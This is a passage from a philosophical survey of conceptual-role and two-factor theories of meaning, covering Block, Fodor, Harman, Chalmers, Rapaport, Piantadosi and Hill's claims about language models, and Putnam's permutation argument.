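Block's rule of reference excludes some mismatches, but perhaps only those in which the referent is the wrong kind of thing. If the rule for "water" picks out whatever has the right causal connection with uses of the word, "water" cannot refer to the number four, because on the usual view numbers do not cause anything. The rule does not obviously exclude Fodor's example. Dogs and grass both have causes and effects, and on Block's view their names may share one rule. A word with the rest of the role of "grass" would then refer to dogs if its uses had the right causal connection with dogs.

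A stricter rule might require most of what the thinker believes about the referent to be true of it. This would exclude dogs as the referent of a word with the role of "grass", but it would also bring back the cluster theory and so exclude Kripke's fig merchant, to whom the name "Moses" refers even though people use it in a way that fits a prophet. A rule that excluded every mismatch between role and referent would therefore exclude some things that words do refer to.

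Toribio objects that Block's account is "metatheoretical" because it tells philosophers which theory of reference is true of a word. She wants it instead to explain how a thinker's abilities to tell things apart connect the thinker with a particular referent, and she thinks these abilities do not require any special conception of that referent. She is right that Block does not explain this, but he never claimed that conceptual role alone determines the referent. Her objection is therefore best understood as a request for the missing causal explanation.

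One such story appeals to the way people learn words. A child hears "water" while drinking, bathing and spilling things. These occasions causally connect the word with H₂O and teach the child to expect that water will pour and can be drunk. On Twin Earth, similar occasions connect the word with XYZ and teach the same expectations. Role and reference then agree because they share a history, much as two clocks agree because they receive the same radio signal, although neither controls the other. It is hard to imagine an ordinary history that would connect a word with dogs but teach the child to treat it as a word for grass.

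The shared history explains why role and reference usually match, but it does not make a mismatch impossible. An accidental duplicate of an adult would have the adult's short-armed roles without any of the history. The explanation also uses facts about learning that are not part of either factor, so two-factor theorists who rely on it admit that their theory needs supplementing. This is a bigger admission for Block, who wanted to explain how the factors are related, than for theorists who wanted only to say what content consists of.

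The shared history also helps less with words that people learn from others. Block says he does not know whether a Twin's sentence could have the same role as his "Water is wet" but a truth condition about numbers. He suspects that someone could argue for this from Burge's arguments about deference, the willingness to let other speakers settle what a word applies to. An example elsewhere in the same paper shows how this might work. In it, a Twin uses "brown" as Block does, but the Twin's community uses it to mean *fake*. When the Twin learns this, he takes back "Brown cows are cows", since fake cows are not cows. Block thinks the Twin is right to call his earlier statement false.

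Block uses this example to argue about analytic truth, but it is also a mismatch case, because most of the Twin's use of "brown" suits a colour but the word applies to fakes. This happens because both Block and his Twin are willing to accept correction from other speakers, and this willingness is part of their use of the word. The case also requires other speakers whose use of "brown" does suit fakes. Deference can therefore give some people mismatched words, but not everybody, and it does not show that a thinker who never deferred to anyone could have one.

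### Toribio on the independence of the factors

Toribio also directly criticises McGinn's claim that the two factors are independent. McGinn holds that what someone grasps in understanding a sentence is the same as what someone believes when the sentence states their belief. This suggests that people grasp and believe a single thing, a proposition. Yet McGinn also admits that, if the factors are independent, no single thing both has a truth value and determines what a sentence tells the thinker. Toribio finds it suspicious that a theory should begin with propositions and end by abolishing them.

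Toribio considers a more charitable reading of McGinn. "Cicero is Tully" can be news to somebody, but it is also necessarily true, because Cicero could not have been a different man from himself. McGinn attributes the first fact to role and the second to reference, and it helps him that neither factor determines the other. Toribio accepts that this may be what he has in mind, but she thinks he still has to say how the two factors are related. Psychologists cannot explain how learning improves an organism's dealings with its surroundings if they study internal states and surroundings in separate theories.

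This is a strong argument for a theory that connects the factors, but a weaker argument that they are not distinct. A full account of how children learn words would relate a child's inferences to the things around the child, but the two would still be different. Toribio's arguments therefore support the charge of a missing explanation more than the charge of contradiction.

*Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* takes nearly the opposite view of what psychologists need. It accepts that theorists can specify both factors, but holds that the external one is available only from a third-person point of view and that the internal one is enough to explain how someone understands language. If so, the link between the factors matters less to a theory of understanding, though it would still help explain why a person who understands "There is water in the jug" gets a drink by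 acting on it.

Another motive for the two-factor theory may be to make room for error. Suppose that every use of a word helped to fix its meaning, and that a child called both dogs and foxes "dog". The word would then mean *dog or fox*, and the child would not have made a mistake. Adding reference as a second factor seems to supply a standard by which some uses are wrong. But if role and reference point to different contents, a critic can ask why reference should take priority, and answering that the role must be mistaken would beg the question.

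Senor's reply to Fodor also helps here. If role does not supply a truth condition, reference alone determines what is true, even when the child uses "dog" for foxes. But the theory of reference faces the same difficulty, because foxes as well as dogs cause the child to say "dog". A causal theorist has to explain why the word refers only to dogs. A two-factor theory can therefore allow for error only if its account of reference already does.

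### Holism as a separate problem

Even if role and reference always matched, two-factor theorists would still lack a criterion for which inferences belong to a role. Including every inference leads to holism. In Block's example, one person infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake" and another does not. Holism implies that they mean different things by "Rattling snakes are dangerous", so it is hard to see how they disagree when one accepts the sentence and the other rejects it. For the same reason, it seems that a person could never change their mind. According to Jacob (2020), in *Coping with informational atomism*, Fodor rejected holism because he thought it threatened the lawlike character of psychological explanation and led towards relativism.

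Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, calls the usual argument for holism a fallacy. The argument is that some inferences matter to meaning and nobody has a principled way to separate them from the rest, so all inferences must matter. There is no principled line between bald and not bald either, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. However, anyone who thinks that only some inferences matter still has to say which ones.

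Two-factor theorists can explain disagreement by appealing to reference. Someone who once asserted "Toads cause warts" and now denies it has changed the sentence's role, but the words still refer to toads and warts. The sentence therefore has the same truth condition, and the person now denies what they once asserted. This explanation works only if reference stays the same while role changes. A theory on which neither reference nor the whole role could change without the other would avoid mismatches, but it would also make disagreement impossible. Two-factor theorists therefore have a reason to let the factors vary somewhat independently.

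Fodor and LePore's example of a psychological law is that the belief that one is in immediate danger causes the body to release adrenalin. If holism is true, no single belief fits this description, because each person's version is slightly different. Block and Senor reply that many laws generalise about contents without naming any. For example, people who want something and believe they must do a certain thing to get it tend to do that thing. Senor also cites research on reasoning from "If P, then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". In one experiment, 96% of people failed a simple task that required this step. He thinks the difficulty does not depend on what P and Q are, though he accepts that people do much better in some contexts, which he attributes to familiarity.

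Some generalisations do depend on what a thought is about. People who eat peanuts tend to want more of them, but this is not true of every food, as Senor shows with Brussels sprouts. He suggests that such generalisations classify desires by what would satisfy them. On a two-factor theory, reference helps to determine what would satisfy a desire, so differences in role do not matter here. A desire that only more peanuts would satisfy falls under the generalisation whether or not the person thinks peanuts are bad for the heart.

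### The brown cow and the inconsistent triad

In 1991 Fodor and LePore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, set aside these consequences of holism and argued that role theories also conflict with basic assumptions about language. They claimed that nobody can consistently hold all of the following:

- The meaning of an expression is its inferential role.
- Language is compositional, which means that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its structure and the meanings of its parts.
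- There is no principled distinction between analytic truths, which are true by virtue of meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which also depend on how the world is.

If somebody believes that brown cows are dangerous, the role of "brown cow" for that person includes an inference to "dangerous". This inference does not seem to come from the meaning of "brown" or "cow", because it depends on what the person believes about brown cows. If language is compositional and role is not, then meaning cannot be role.

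Fodor and LePore apply the same argument to Field's probabilities. Imagine that Anna and Ben are farmers who both believe that there are 1,000 cows and 10,000 brown things, including 10 brown cows. Anna thinks that nine of the brown cows are dangerous, and that no other cow and no other brown thing is. Ben thinks that no brown cow is dangerous, but that nine other cows and nine other brown things are. Their degrees of belief follow these proportions:

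| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A cow is dangerous | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| A brown thing is dangerous | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| A brown cow is dangerous | 90% | 0% |

The first two rows are the same for both farmers but the third differs, so no rule could calculate the third from the first two.

Block replies that Field's roles consist of conditional probabilities, not plain ones like these. The role of "This cow is dangerous" therefore includes its probability given "This cow is brown", which is 90% for Anna and 0% for Ben. "This cow is dangerous" already has a different role for each farmer, so the difference in the third row does not show that roles fail to be compositional. Block's own example uses rattling snakes, but the calculation is the same.

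Block extends the reply to inferences in general. If the meaning of a sentence consists of the inferences to and from it, and the meaning of a word consists of the meanings of all the sentences that contain it, then the meaning of "snake" already includes the information that rattling snakes are dangerous. Anyone who had the meaning of "water" in this sense could find the meaning of "Water floats ships" by looking up that sentence there. Block calls this hyper-compositionality and argues that it is a genuine, if extreme, form of compositionality.

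The reply removes the inconsistency, but it does not explain how people can understand indefinitely many sentences, or why anyone who can say that John loves Mary can also say that Mary loves John. Fodor and LePore wanted compositionality to explain both. If a word's meaning already includes the meanings of all the sentences it appears in, that meaning does not explain how somebody understands a new sentence. Block answers that this question is about how people represent and combine meanings, which a purely semantic theory does not have to settle. His answer is defensible, but it fits poorly with his 1986 paper, where he recommended his theory as a semantics for psychology and included compositionality among the things it should explain.

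Toribio thinks that role theorists can explain part of what is missing. She uses a distinction from Tim van Gelder between expressions that physically contain their parts, as "brown cow" contains "brown", and expressions from which a reliable procedure can recover the parts. His example is Gödel numbering, a way of coding formulas as numbers. In the code she quotes, the number for P is 32 and the number for (P & Q) is 51,342,984,000. These numbers fit a scheme that gives each symbol a code and uses the codes as powers of successive prime numbers:

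$$2^6 \times 3^5 \times 5^3 \times 7^4 \times 11^1 = 51{,}342{,}984{,}000$$

The powers stand for "(", P, "&", Q and ")" in order, and P by itself is 2⁵, or 32. The digits 32 do not appear in the formula's number, but anyone can recover the formula by factorising that number. Toribio suggests that role theorists could use this second way to explain simple sensory concepts, such as those an infant uses in reaching for surfaces. She argues that thoughts expressed in language need parts that stay the same from one sentence to another, and she agrees with Fodor and LePore that role theorists cannot explain these.

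A role theorist might instead count only analytic inferences, so that the role of "brown cow" includes the inference to "animal" but not the inference to "dangerous". Fodor and LePore object that this is circular, because an analytic inference is one that holds by virtue of meaning, and the theory was supposed to explain meaning. They accept that compositionality makes the inference from "brown cow" to "brown" analytic, because that inference depends only on the structure of the phrase. But the inference from "cow" to "animal" depends on the word itself, and many philosophers think the distinction between analytic and synthetic fails in such cases. Making analyticity a matter of degree does not obviously help, because compositionality would then be a matter of degree too, and a language that could express the thought that John loves Mary might only "sort of" be able to express the thought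 that Mary loves John.

Block reports that Fodor and LePore also argue in their book that counting every inference as part of meaning would make every inference analytic, which they consider absurd. He answers that an inference can be part of a word's narrow meaning without being analytic. Narrow content is not true or false until the environment determines what the words refer to, so it cannot be true by virtue of meaning. He borrows an example from Stephen White, in which "water" refers to H₂O on a Twin Earth where water is rare, and most of the things that people there call "liquid" are slippery, granular solids. The inference from "water" to "liquid" is part of the word's role on both planets, but on Twin Earth it leads from a truth to a falsehood, because the sentence "Water is a liquid" is false there.

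This defence works for short-armed roles, and Block says he is not defending holism about wide content. In 1987 he argued that a two-factor theory is equivalent to a theory with a single long-armed role, the kind Harman favours. He withdrew the claim in 1993 because the two theories differ if holism is true. A two-factor theorist can count every inference towards role and still say that two people disagree about the same toads, because reference is a separate factor. A long-armed theorist who counted every inference would have no separate factor of reference to appeal to.

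## Views that leave no gap between role and reference

The linking objection applies only to theories that treat role and reference as separate factors, so one way to avoid it is to have a single factor. Harman extends role to include the things a thought is about. Fodor once proposed a function that takes a thinker's surroundings and gives a truth condition. He later removed role from content and kept reference, while some defenders of role have set reference aside.

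### Harman's long-armed role

According to Rapaport's *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Harman distinguishes using symbols to communicate from using them to think, as when someone adds up a column of figures. Harman holds that thinking is the basic use, and he doesn't count Morse code as a language because people use it only to communicate. On his theory, a sentence gets its meaning from the thought it expresses, and the thought gets its content from its role in the person's psychology.

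A two-factor theorist could accept much of this for narrow content. Harman differs in what he includes in the role. In a passage Block quotes, he writes that a concept is the concept *red* partly because of its role in perceiving red objects in the external world. Similarly, a concept is the concept of danger partly because of how thoughts containing it affect action. The role of a person's symbol for water would therefore start with the water in a tap, pass through inferences and decisions, and end with the person drinking the water.

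On this theory, nobody has to explain what connects an internal role to H₂O, because H₂O is already part of the role. It also suits explanations of successful action, since the role of the belief that there is water in the jug includes the water as well as the reasoning. Harman does not need narrow content either. The Twins' symbols have different roles because one Twin interacts with H₂O and the other with XYZ.

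Block replied in 1986 that Harman could handle reference only by building a theory of reference into his roles. Suppose a traveller from Earth lands her spaceship in a lake on Twin Earth and, knowing nothing about XYZ, radios home "Surrounded by water". She is perceiving and dealing with XYZ at that moment, so if the role of her word "water" includes that liquid, her message is true. But Harman agrees with Putnam that it is false, so he says that the role depends on the normal context, and therefore on the liquid she normally uses the word for.

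Putnam also described a person who knows the same things about elms as about beeches, apart from their names. The person's word "elm" still refers to elms. Harman explains this by extending the word's role to include its role in the minds of experts who can tell the trees apart. Block then asks about someone who overhears a conversation about Aristotle, misunderstands it and forms mostly false beliefs about him. This person can still refer to Aristotle. To explain how, Harman might have to extend the name's role through a series of speakers back to ancient Greece.

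Theorists of reference already use normal contexts, experts and chains of speakers to explain these cases. Block therefore suggests that anyone could turn Harman's theory into a two-factor theory by cutting each role at the skin. The inner piece would be a short-armed role. If the outer piece amounted to a familiar theory of reference, the two theories would differ only in words. (Block later accepted that they also differ if holism is true.)

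Harman could answer that a theorist's ability to describe two parts of something separately does not show that the parts are independent. A thermostat senses the temperature of a room and switches on the boiler that heats it. An engineer can describe the wiring without mentioning the room, but that description alone does not explain why the room stays warm. Similarly, a person's symbol for water may keep its inner role because of what happens when the person drinks and washes.

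This is a good reason to study the whole role, but it doesn't explain why the parts fit together. A careless installer could connect a thermostat in one room to the heating in another. Similarly, a long-armed role could combine perceptual connections to dogs with inferences that suit grass.

### Narrow content as a function

Fodor criticised two-factor theories in *Psychosemantics*, but in the same book he wanted the Twins to share something that could explain why they behave alike. He proposed that they share the function, described earlier, from surroundings to truth conditions. For the word "water", the corresponding function *f* gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

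On this proposal, the referent is whatever the function yields for the thinker's surroundings, so it must match the function. There is no need to explain why *f* is paired with H₂O on Earth and not with dogs, because a function that yielded dogs there would be a different function.

Fodor accepted that narrow content of this kind is only potentially content, since it has no truth condition until somebody specifies the surroundings. People cannot express it with the word "water", because a speaker on Earth who uses that word already refers to H₂O.

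Theorists also have to explain what determines which function a thinker has. To work out *f*, they must hold something about the word constant while they imagine it in other surroundings and decide what it would refer to there. Block and Robert Stalnaker raised a version of this problem in 1999 against Chalmers, who had developed a related theory. As Ball explains in *Two-Dimensionalism and the Social Character of Meaning*, they argued that an expression could have meant anything, so it is uninteresting to ask what the same expression would refer to in every possible world. Chalmers agrees that there are worlds in which the words "bachelors are unmarried" mean that horses are cows.

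Holding the word's full meaning constant would not help, because Fodor wanted the function to explain part of that meaning. A theorist could instead hold the short-armed role constant. This gives a sensible function, but Block's rule of reference already supplies the same one, and the theorist would be relying on role to get it.

Chalmers takes another approach. He considers how the actual person, with her actual ways of using a word, would apply it if she learned that the world was a certain way. The theorist describes a scenario in full, asks her to suppose that it is actual, and asks what "water" refers to. Her judgements, corrected for mistakes and for limits of memory and intelligence, determine what Chalmers calls the primary intension of the word. The secondary intension gives the word's referent in other possible worlds once the actual world has settled what the word refers to. These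 two kinds of intension give the theory its name, two-dimensionalism. For a speaker on Earth, they compare as follows:

| | Scenario A: the lakes contain H₂O | Scenario B: the lakes contain XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| Primary intension of "water" (suppose this scenario is actual) | H₂O | XYZ |
| Secondary intension of "water" (scenario A is in fact actual) | H₂O | H₂O, if there is any |

The Twins share the first row but differ in the second, because the word on Twin Earth has a secondary intension that gives XYZ in both scenarios. The table also shows how "Water is H₂O" can be informative even if water could not have been anything else. The sentence is true in both scenarios by its secondary intension, but true only in scenario A by its primary intension, so a person who does not know which scenario is actual has something to learn.

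Chalmers also uses primary intensions to explain reasoning. In Ball's example, two game show contestants can each win a prize by naming a bright object that is visible in the evening sky. "Hesperus" is a name for Venus as seen in the evening, and "Phosphorus" is a name for Venus as seen in the morning. Both contestants believe that Hesperus is visible in the evening. Hammurabi also believes that Hesperus is bright, so he names it and wins. Shammurabi instead believes that Phosphorus is bright, so he doesn't win.

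Chalmers can explain the difference by considering scenarios where the two names refer to different objects. In one of them, Phosphorus is bright, while Hesperus is visible in the evening but dim. Everything Shammurabi believes is true in that scenario, but the conclusion that Hesperus is both bright and visible in the evening is false, so his beliefs do not entitle him to it. Hammurabi's conclusion is true in every scenario where his two beliefs are true. If this explanation works, the function that gives a thought its referent also determines which inferences the thought supports. The explanation would also answer Carruthers's complaint that Fodor's function is too thin to distinguish the thoughts in cases like Frege's.

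Ball is not convinced that Chalmers's account works. He points out that anybody can define a relation between beliefs and contents. For example, he stipulates that every belief has the "z-content" that Ball is a genius. Psychologists can ignore z-contents, and they could ignore primary intensions too unless these explain something. According to Chalmers, "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial because its primary intension is true in every scenario, which makes the sentence a priori, or knowable without evidence from experience. Ball imagines a thinker who would in principle give up any belief given strong enough evidence against it, especially evidence from experts, so nothing is a priori for this thinker. By Chalmers's standard, the thinker should find "Hesperus is Hesperus" as informative as "Hesperus is Phosphorus". But the thinker could be very similar to ordinary people, who find only the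 second informative.

Chalmers could reply that he is explaining how actual people think, so an imaginary thinker does not matter. Ball answers that a good explanation must identify what makes the difference. An igneous rock falls when someone drops it, but not because it is igneous. Similarly, if a thinker without a priori beliefs would still find one sentence trivial and the other informative, something else probably explains the contrast in ordinary people too.

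One could also reply that a person who gave up "Hesperus is Hesperus" would have changed what the words mean. Ball uses cases like Burge's because they make such replies harder to defend. When the man in Burge's story learns from a doctor that arthritis affects only the joints, he seems to correct a belief about arthritis rather than give the word a new meaning.

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue more generally, in their book *Narrow Content* (2018), that no content fixed by a thinker's internal state serves the purposes philosophers have for it. In one of their arguments, a thinker whose left and right halves are exact mirror images has two thoughts at once. The thoughts match internally but are about different objects, so one could be true and the other false. A function that takes only the person, the time and the surrounding world must give both thoughts the same truth value.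 A defender of narrow content could add the individual thought and its connections with objects to the function's input, but these connections are much of what a theory of reference is supposed to describe.

Chalmers's procedure also relies on descriptions of scenarios that the person must already understand. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* (Chalmers 2021) deals with this by dividing representations into two tiers. The method for the upper tier comes from Rudolf Carnap, who proposed to find out what someone means by "horse" by presenting cases, in words or pictures, and asking whether each is a horse. Each answer is an inference from a description to a judgement, so the meaning of "horse" depends on a short-armed role.

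Inference relates one mental state to another, and Chalmers accepts that this leaves a gap between mind and world. The lower tier is supposed to bridge the gap with a fairly small group of simple representations, typically perceptual ones. Depending on the theory, these get their content from causes, biological functions or conscious experience rather than inference. Chalmers thinks that philosophers made little progress on explaining content for about two decades from the mid-1990s because each sought a single theory to cover every mental state. Causal theories seemed promising for perception but hopeless for a concept such as *democracy*, while inferential theories had the opposite problem. The division lets philosophers use each kind of theory for the cases it suits. However, a mistake about the lower tier would affect everything above it.

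### Fodor's reference without role

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, Fodor held a version of conceptual role theory in the 1960s and early 1970s. On that view, the concept *bachelor* has the same internal structure as the phrase "unmarried adult male". He gave the view up partly because of experiments he and his colleagues ran on how people understand sentences. One test sentence said that if nearly all the men in a room are "bachelors", few of them have spouses. People seemed to find it easier than versions that used "not married" or "unmarried" instead. If understanding "bachelor" involved recovering a hidden negative, the "bachelors" version should have been about as hard as the others. Other researchers have explained the result differently.

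By the 1990s, Fodor had given up narrow content as well. He held that concepts such as *dog* have no internal structure and that their content is simply what they refer to. On this view, called informational atomism, having a concept requires almost no particular beliefs. Fodor thought this was right because people can think about things even when their beliefs about them are very strange. The philosopher George Berkeley, for example, thought that chairs are mental, and Fodor asked whether to conclude that Berkeley lacked the concept *chair* or the concept *mental*.

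Atomists still have to make room for error, because foxes as well as dogs can cause a child to think of a dog. Fodor's solution is asymmetric dependence. Suppose that people have an internal symbol, HORSE. Horses cause people to use it, and so do cows on dark nights, when people mistake them for horses. The two connections depend on each other in only one direction:

- If horses did not cause people to use HORSE, cows on dark nights would not either, because cows have this effect only when people take them for horses.
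- If cows on dark nights did not cause people to use HORSE, perhaps because people could see better in the dark, horses still would.

HORSE therefore means *horse*, not *horse or cow on a dark night*, so applying it to a cow is a mistake. Fodor offered this as a sufficient condition for a symbol to have a meaning, without claiming that every meaning arises this way.

One of the many objections to this account is that its result depends on how someone imagines breaking the connection between horses and the symbol HORSE. Suppose that people use HORSE whenever they see a certain four-legged outline. If horses changed shape, they would stop causing people to use the symbol, but cows on dark nights would continue to do so for a while. The connection with cows would survive without the connection with horses. Fodor has to exclude such cases without assuming that HORSE means *horse*.

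Role also has a place in Fodor's causal account of reference. He accepted that dogs reliably cause people to use the symbol DOG only because people know things about dogs, such as what they look like and that they bark. He called this a fact about engineering and held that a symbol's content depends on whether the mind responds to dogs, not on how it does so. An atomist can use the engineering to explain why role and reference usually fit. A person who expected dogs to have leaves and roots would be bad at recognising them, so the connection between DOG and dogs would weaken. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes role a cause of reference even though Fodor had removed role from content.

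Cases like Frege's are harder for atomism. If content is only reference, Hammurabi's belief that Hesperus is bright has the same content as Shammurabi's belief that Phosphorus is bright, but only Hammurabi wins the prize. Fodor later explained such differences by the vehicles of the thoughts. He and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the example of the concepts *the morning star* and *the evening star*. Only the symbol for the first has a part that expresses *morning*, so nobody can have that concept without having the concept *morning*. "Cicero" and "Tully" have no such parts, but they can still correspond to two different symbols. On Fodor's view, the mind's computations respond to the form of symbols, so a person can use one symbol in an inference and fail to use the other.

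Psychologists therefore cannot explain the contestants' behaviour by the contents of their beliefs. Fodor wanted psychologists to explain behaviour by content, so he argued that these cases are rare exceptions, because people who often failed to notice that two of their symbols had the same referent would not manage their lives very well.

The reply is plausible for "Cicero" and "Tully", but less so for Block's example of a person about to be run over. Someone who thinks "Ned Block is in danger" will jump only if he also thinks "I am Ned Block". Nearly everyone knows their own name, but they still have to use that knowledge to get from the thought about the named person to the thought "I am in danger". A psychologist who wants to say that different people jump because they all have "I" thoughts also needs a way to match symbols across people. The obvious way is to compare what the symbols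 do, that is, their roles.

### Rapaport's role without reference

Rapaport, opposite to Fodor, keeps only role in his account of understanding. His example is Cassie, an artificial agent whose mind is a network of nodes in a program called SNePS. When another agent, Oscar, says that something is round, Cassie finds or builds nodes for the object and for roundness and links them. If she later learns that round things have curved surfaces, the node for roundness gains more links. On Rapaport's view, the node's meaning is its place in the whole network, and Cassie understands roundness better as she adds links.

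Rapaport allows that Cassie's word may denote an object outside her, but argues that this relation is no use to her, because she can compare her word only with other representations in her own network. Oscar can say that her word denotes a certain object, but only by relating his representation of the word to his representation of the object. If he says that one of her statements is true, he is saying that he believes it too. Rapaport rejects the part of Harman's theory that extends role to things in the world because it also describes Cassie from somebody else's point of view.

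Barry Loewer argued that people need truth conditions to understand one another. In his example, Arabella looks out of a window and says "Es schneit", and Barbarella, who also speaks German, concludes that it is snowing. Loewer explains that Barbarella takes Arabella to be reliable, infers that what she said is true, and knows that "Es schneit" is true if and only if it is snowing. Rapaport thinks two of these steps are unnecessary. Instead, he says, Barbarella builds a mental representation of what Arabella said and believes it because she regards Arabella as reliable. He replaces the rule that reliable speakers say true things with the rule that people ought, other things being equal, to believe what reliable speakers say.

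This reply removes truth conditions from Barbarella's reasoning, but the word "reliable" may reintroduce truth, because a reliable speaker is normally one whose statements are usually true. Rapaport could redefine reliability as agreement with Barbarella's own beliefs. She might then keep trusting someone who shared all her mistakes, but from her own perspective she could not tell that person from a truthful speaker anyway.

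David Lewis raised a more general objection. A person could translate English sentences into an artificial language of "semantic markers" without knowing when any of them would be true, and Lewis thought that this person would not know what the sentences meant. Rapaport answers that translation is all anyone can do. People understand one set of symbols by relating it to another that they already understand, and the process ends with the language they think in, which they understand by using it. He draws a comparison with logic, where logicians may choose a rule of inference because it leads from truths to truths, but a person or computer can apply the rule without checking whether anything is true.

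The comparison also suggests a limit to Rapaport's argument. Explaining why logicians prefer one rule to another requires mentioning truth, and explaining why Cassie's beliefs help her act successfully may require mentioning what they refer to. Reference could matter to this explanation even though Cassie has no access to it, just as enzymes explain how people digest food even though people have no inner access to them. Rapaport's conclusion is therefore most plausible if it concerns only how understanding works from the thinker's own point of view, which is how he usually states it.

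### Piantadosi and Hill on language models

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) applies role theory to a dispute about whether a model trained only on text can learn meanings. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that it cannot. They imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people on land. The octopus might learn to use "coconut" correctly in conversation but could not pick out a coconut, because it has never connected any word with a thing.

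Piantadosi and Hill reply that this argument assumes meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice", although it does not pick out an obvious object, and "perpetual motion machine", although there could not be one. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything it might apply to. A country could use clear glass stamps, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. According to Piantadosi and Hill, people can apply the term to such unfamiliar cases because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery.

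Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers should look for meaning in how a model's internal states relate to one another, and that its training data and design alone cannot settle the matter. They cite work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained on text had recovered important parts of the geometry of colour space. They also note that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a physical system with many dimensions from a single series of measurements. Text might similarly preserve some of the structure of its writers' thoughts. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, which strengthens the case that they acquire complex conceptual roles, but using words successfully does not by itself show what the words refer to.

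Despite their title, Piantadosi and Hill allow that reference matters for some concepts, though not for others. They treat it as an optional aspect of a word's conceptual role. They also suggest that having the right relationships between concepts allows a person to determine the reference. This fits badly with Putnam's view of "water". Piantadosi and Hill say that people revised the reference of "water" when they discovered that it was H₂O, whereas Putnam held that they had been referring to H₂O all along. If Putnam is right, the discovery changed the word's role but not its referent.

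Other critics doubt that a model's internal relationships amount to the right kind of role. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) discusses the word "and", which should be an easy case for role theorists because it does not name anything. On a common version of role theory, thinkers mean conjunction by "and" if they infer "A and B" from "A" and "B" together, and infer each of the two from "A and B". An electronic AND-gate has the same structure, since its output is on only when both inputs are on, but its inputs might represent voltages or lights. The paper concludes that a model that follows the rules for "and" means conjunction only if the sentences it joins already express something true or false.

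A role theorist can answer that an AND-gate is an isolated device, while a model's use of "and" is part of a very large system. Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that AND means conjunction only if it combines in the right way with other symbols, such as TRUE and FALSE. This answer helps only if the larger system narrows down the possible interpretations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also questions whether the processing in language models resembles the inferences that role theorists have in mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that other philosophers defend the models without relying on role, suggesting instead that the models' words inherit reference from human language.

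### Which views dissolve the linking objection

Fodor's mismatch case tests these views. In it, a symbol has the inferential role of "grass" but its causal connections are with dogs.

The objection does not arise for Fodor's atomism or Rapaport's theory, because each uses only one of these facts to settle the content and so neither has to explain how the two combine. On Fodor's view, if the causal connections satisfy his condition, the thinker is thinking about dogs and has some strange beliefs about them, perhaps that they are green and need mowing. On Rapaport's view, the thinker understands the symbol as other people understand "grass", and its connection with dogs matters only to an observer. Psychologists would still want to know why such people do not seem to exist.

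The objection still arises, in a different form, for both Harman's view and Fodor's earlier proposal. On Harman's view, the symbol would have a single role with one part that suits dogs and another that suits grass, so he would have to explain which part determines what the thought is about. On Fodor's proposal, the referent follows once the function is specified, but the theorist still has to explain why a thinker with the role of "grass" has a function that gives grass in ordinary surroundings.

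Chalmers goes further by using the thinker's own judgements about cases to determine the function. If a person would apply a symbol to the green plants on a lawn and refuse to apply it to anything that barks, the symbol cannot refer to dogs. This removes the objection for concepts in the upper tier, but not for the perceptual representations in the lower tier, where a theorist must still explain why a state that represents red also leads to judgements that suit red things.

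What Piantadosi and Hill have to explain depends on which of their claims they rely on. If reference is only one aspect of a larger role, they are in Harman's position and have to explain why the aspects fit together. If the right relationships between concepts are enough to determine the referent, there is nothing left to link. Twin Earth counts against this stronger claim where two substances could fill the same role, but it does not show how many other candidates a rich enough set of relationships would exclude.

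## Whether internal structure alone can pick out referents

Piantadosi and Hill suggest that the right relationships between concepts could determine reference. That depends on whether a theorist may specify what those relationships are. If she may say only that some relation links the concepts, the pattern of links rules out almost no assignment of referents. The same pattern can rule out many assignments if she may add that the relation is, for example, visual similarity.

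### Newman's problem

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman replied to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman showed that structure alone rules out very little. Suppose someone knows only that some relation holds between one thing and a second, between the second and a third, and in no other case. Logicians treat a relation as a set of ordered pairs, so the set containing (cup, pencil) and (pencil, Moon) fits this description, and a similar set could be made from any other three things. The person therefore knows only that at least three things exist.

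Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, describes a problem for global descriptivism, the view that every nonlogical term refers to whatever fits the theory its users accept. On this view, "electron" would refer to whatever plays the role that physicists give to electrons. But the description of that role contains other terms, such as "charge", that also refer by description. If we replace all of these terms with descriptions, we are left with only the claim, in purely logical vocabulary, that some things stand in some relations with a certain pattern. Any world with the right number of things satisfies that claim in countless ways.

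### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam started from an ordinary interpretation of a language and showed how to turn it into a strange one without changing what is true. An interpretation *I* over a collection of objects *D* gives each name *c* an object *I*(*c*). It gives each predicate *P* with *n* places a set *I*(*P*) of lists of *n* objects. Let π be a permutation, which sends each object in *D* to an object in *D* so that no two share a destination and every object is the destination of something. The permuted interpretation is

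$$I_\pi(c) = \pi(I(c))$$

$$I_\pi(P) = \{(\pi(d_1), \dots, \pi(d_n)) : (d_1, \dots, d_n) \in I(P)\}$$

Suppose a world has three objects: the Golden Gate Bridge, the strait beneath it and a loaf of bread. Let the permutation π map the bridge to the loaf, the loaf to the strait and the strait to the bridge.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bridge" | The bridge | The loaf |
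| "Strait" | The strait | The bridge |
| "Loaf" | The loaf | The strait |
| "is steel" | The bridge | The loaf |
| "is edible" | The loaf | The strait |
| "spans" | (bridge, strait) | (loaf, bridge) |

This language has 15 simple sentences, six with the one-place predicates and nine with "spans". On both interpretations, "Bridge is steel", "Loaf is edible" and "Bridge spans Strait" are true, and the other 12 are false. On the permuted interpretation, "Bridge spans Strait" is about the loaf and the bridge, and it is true because "spans" applies to that pair.

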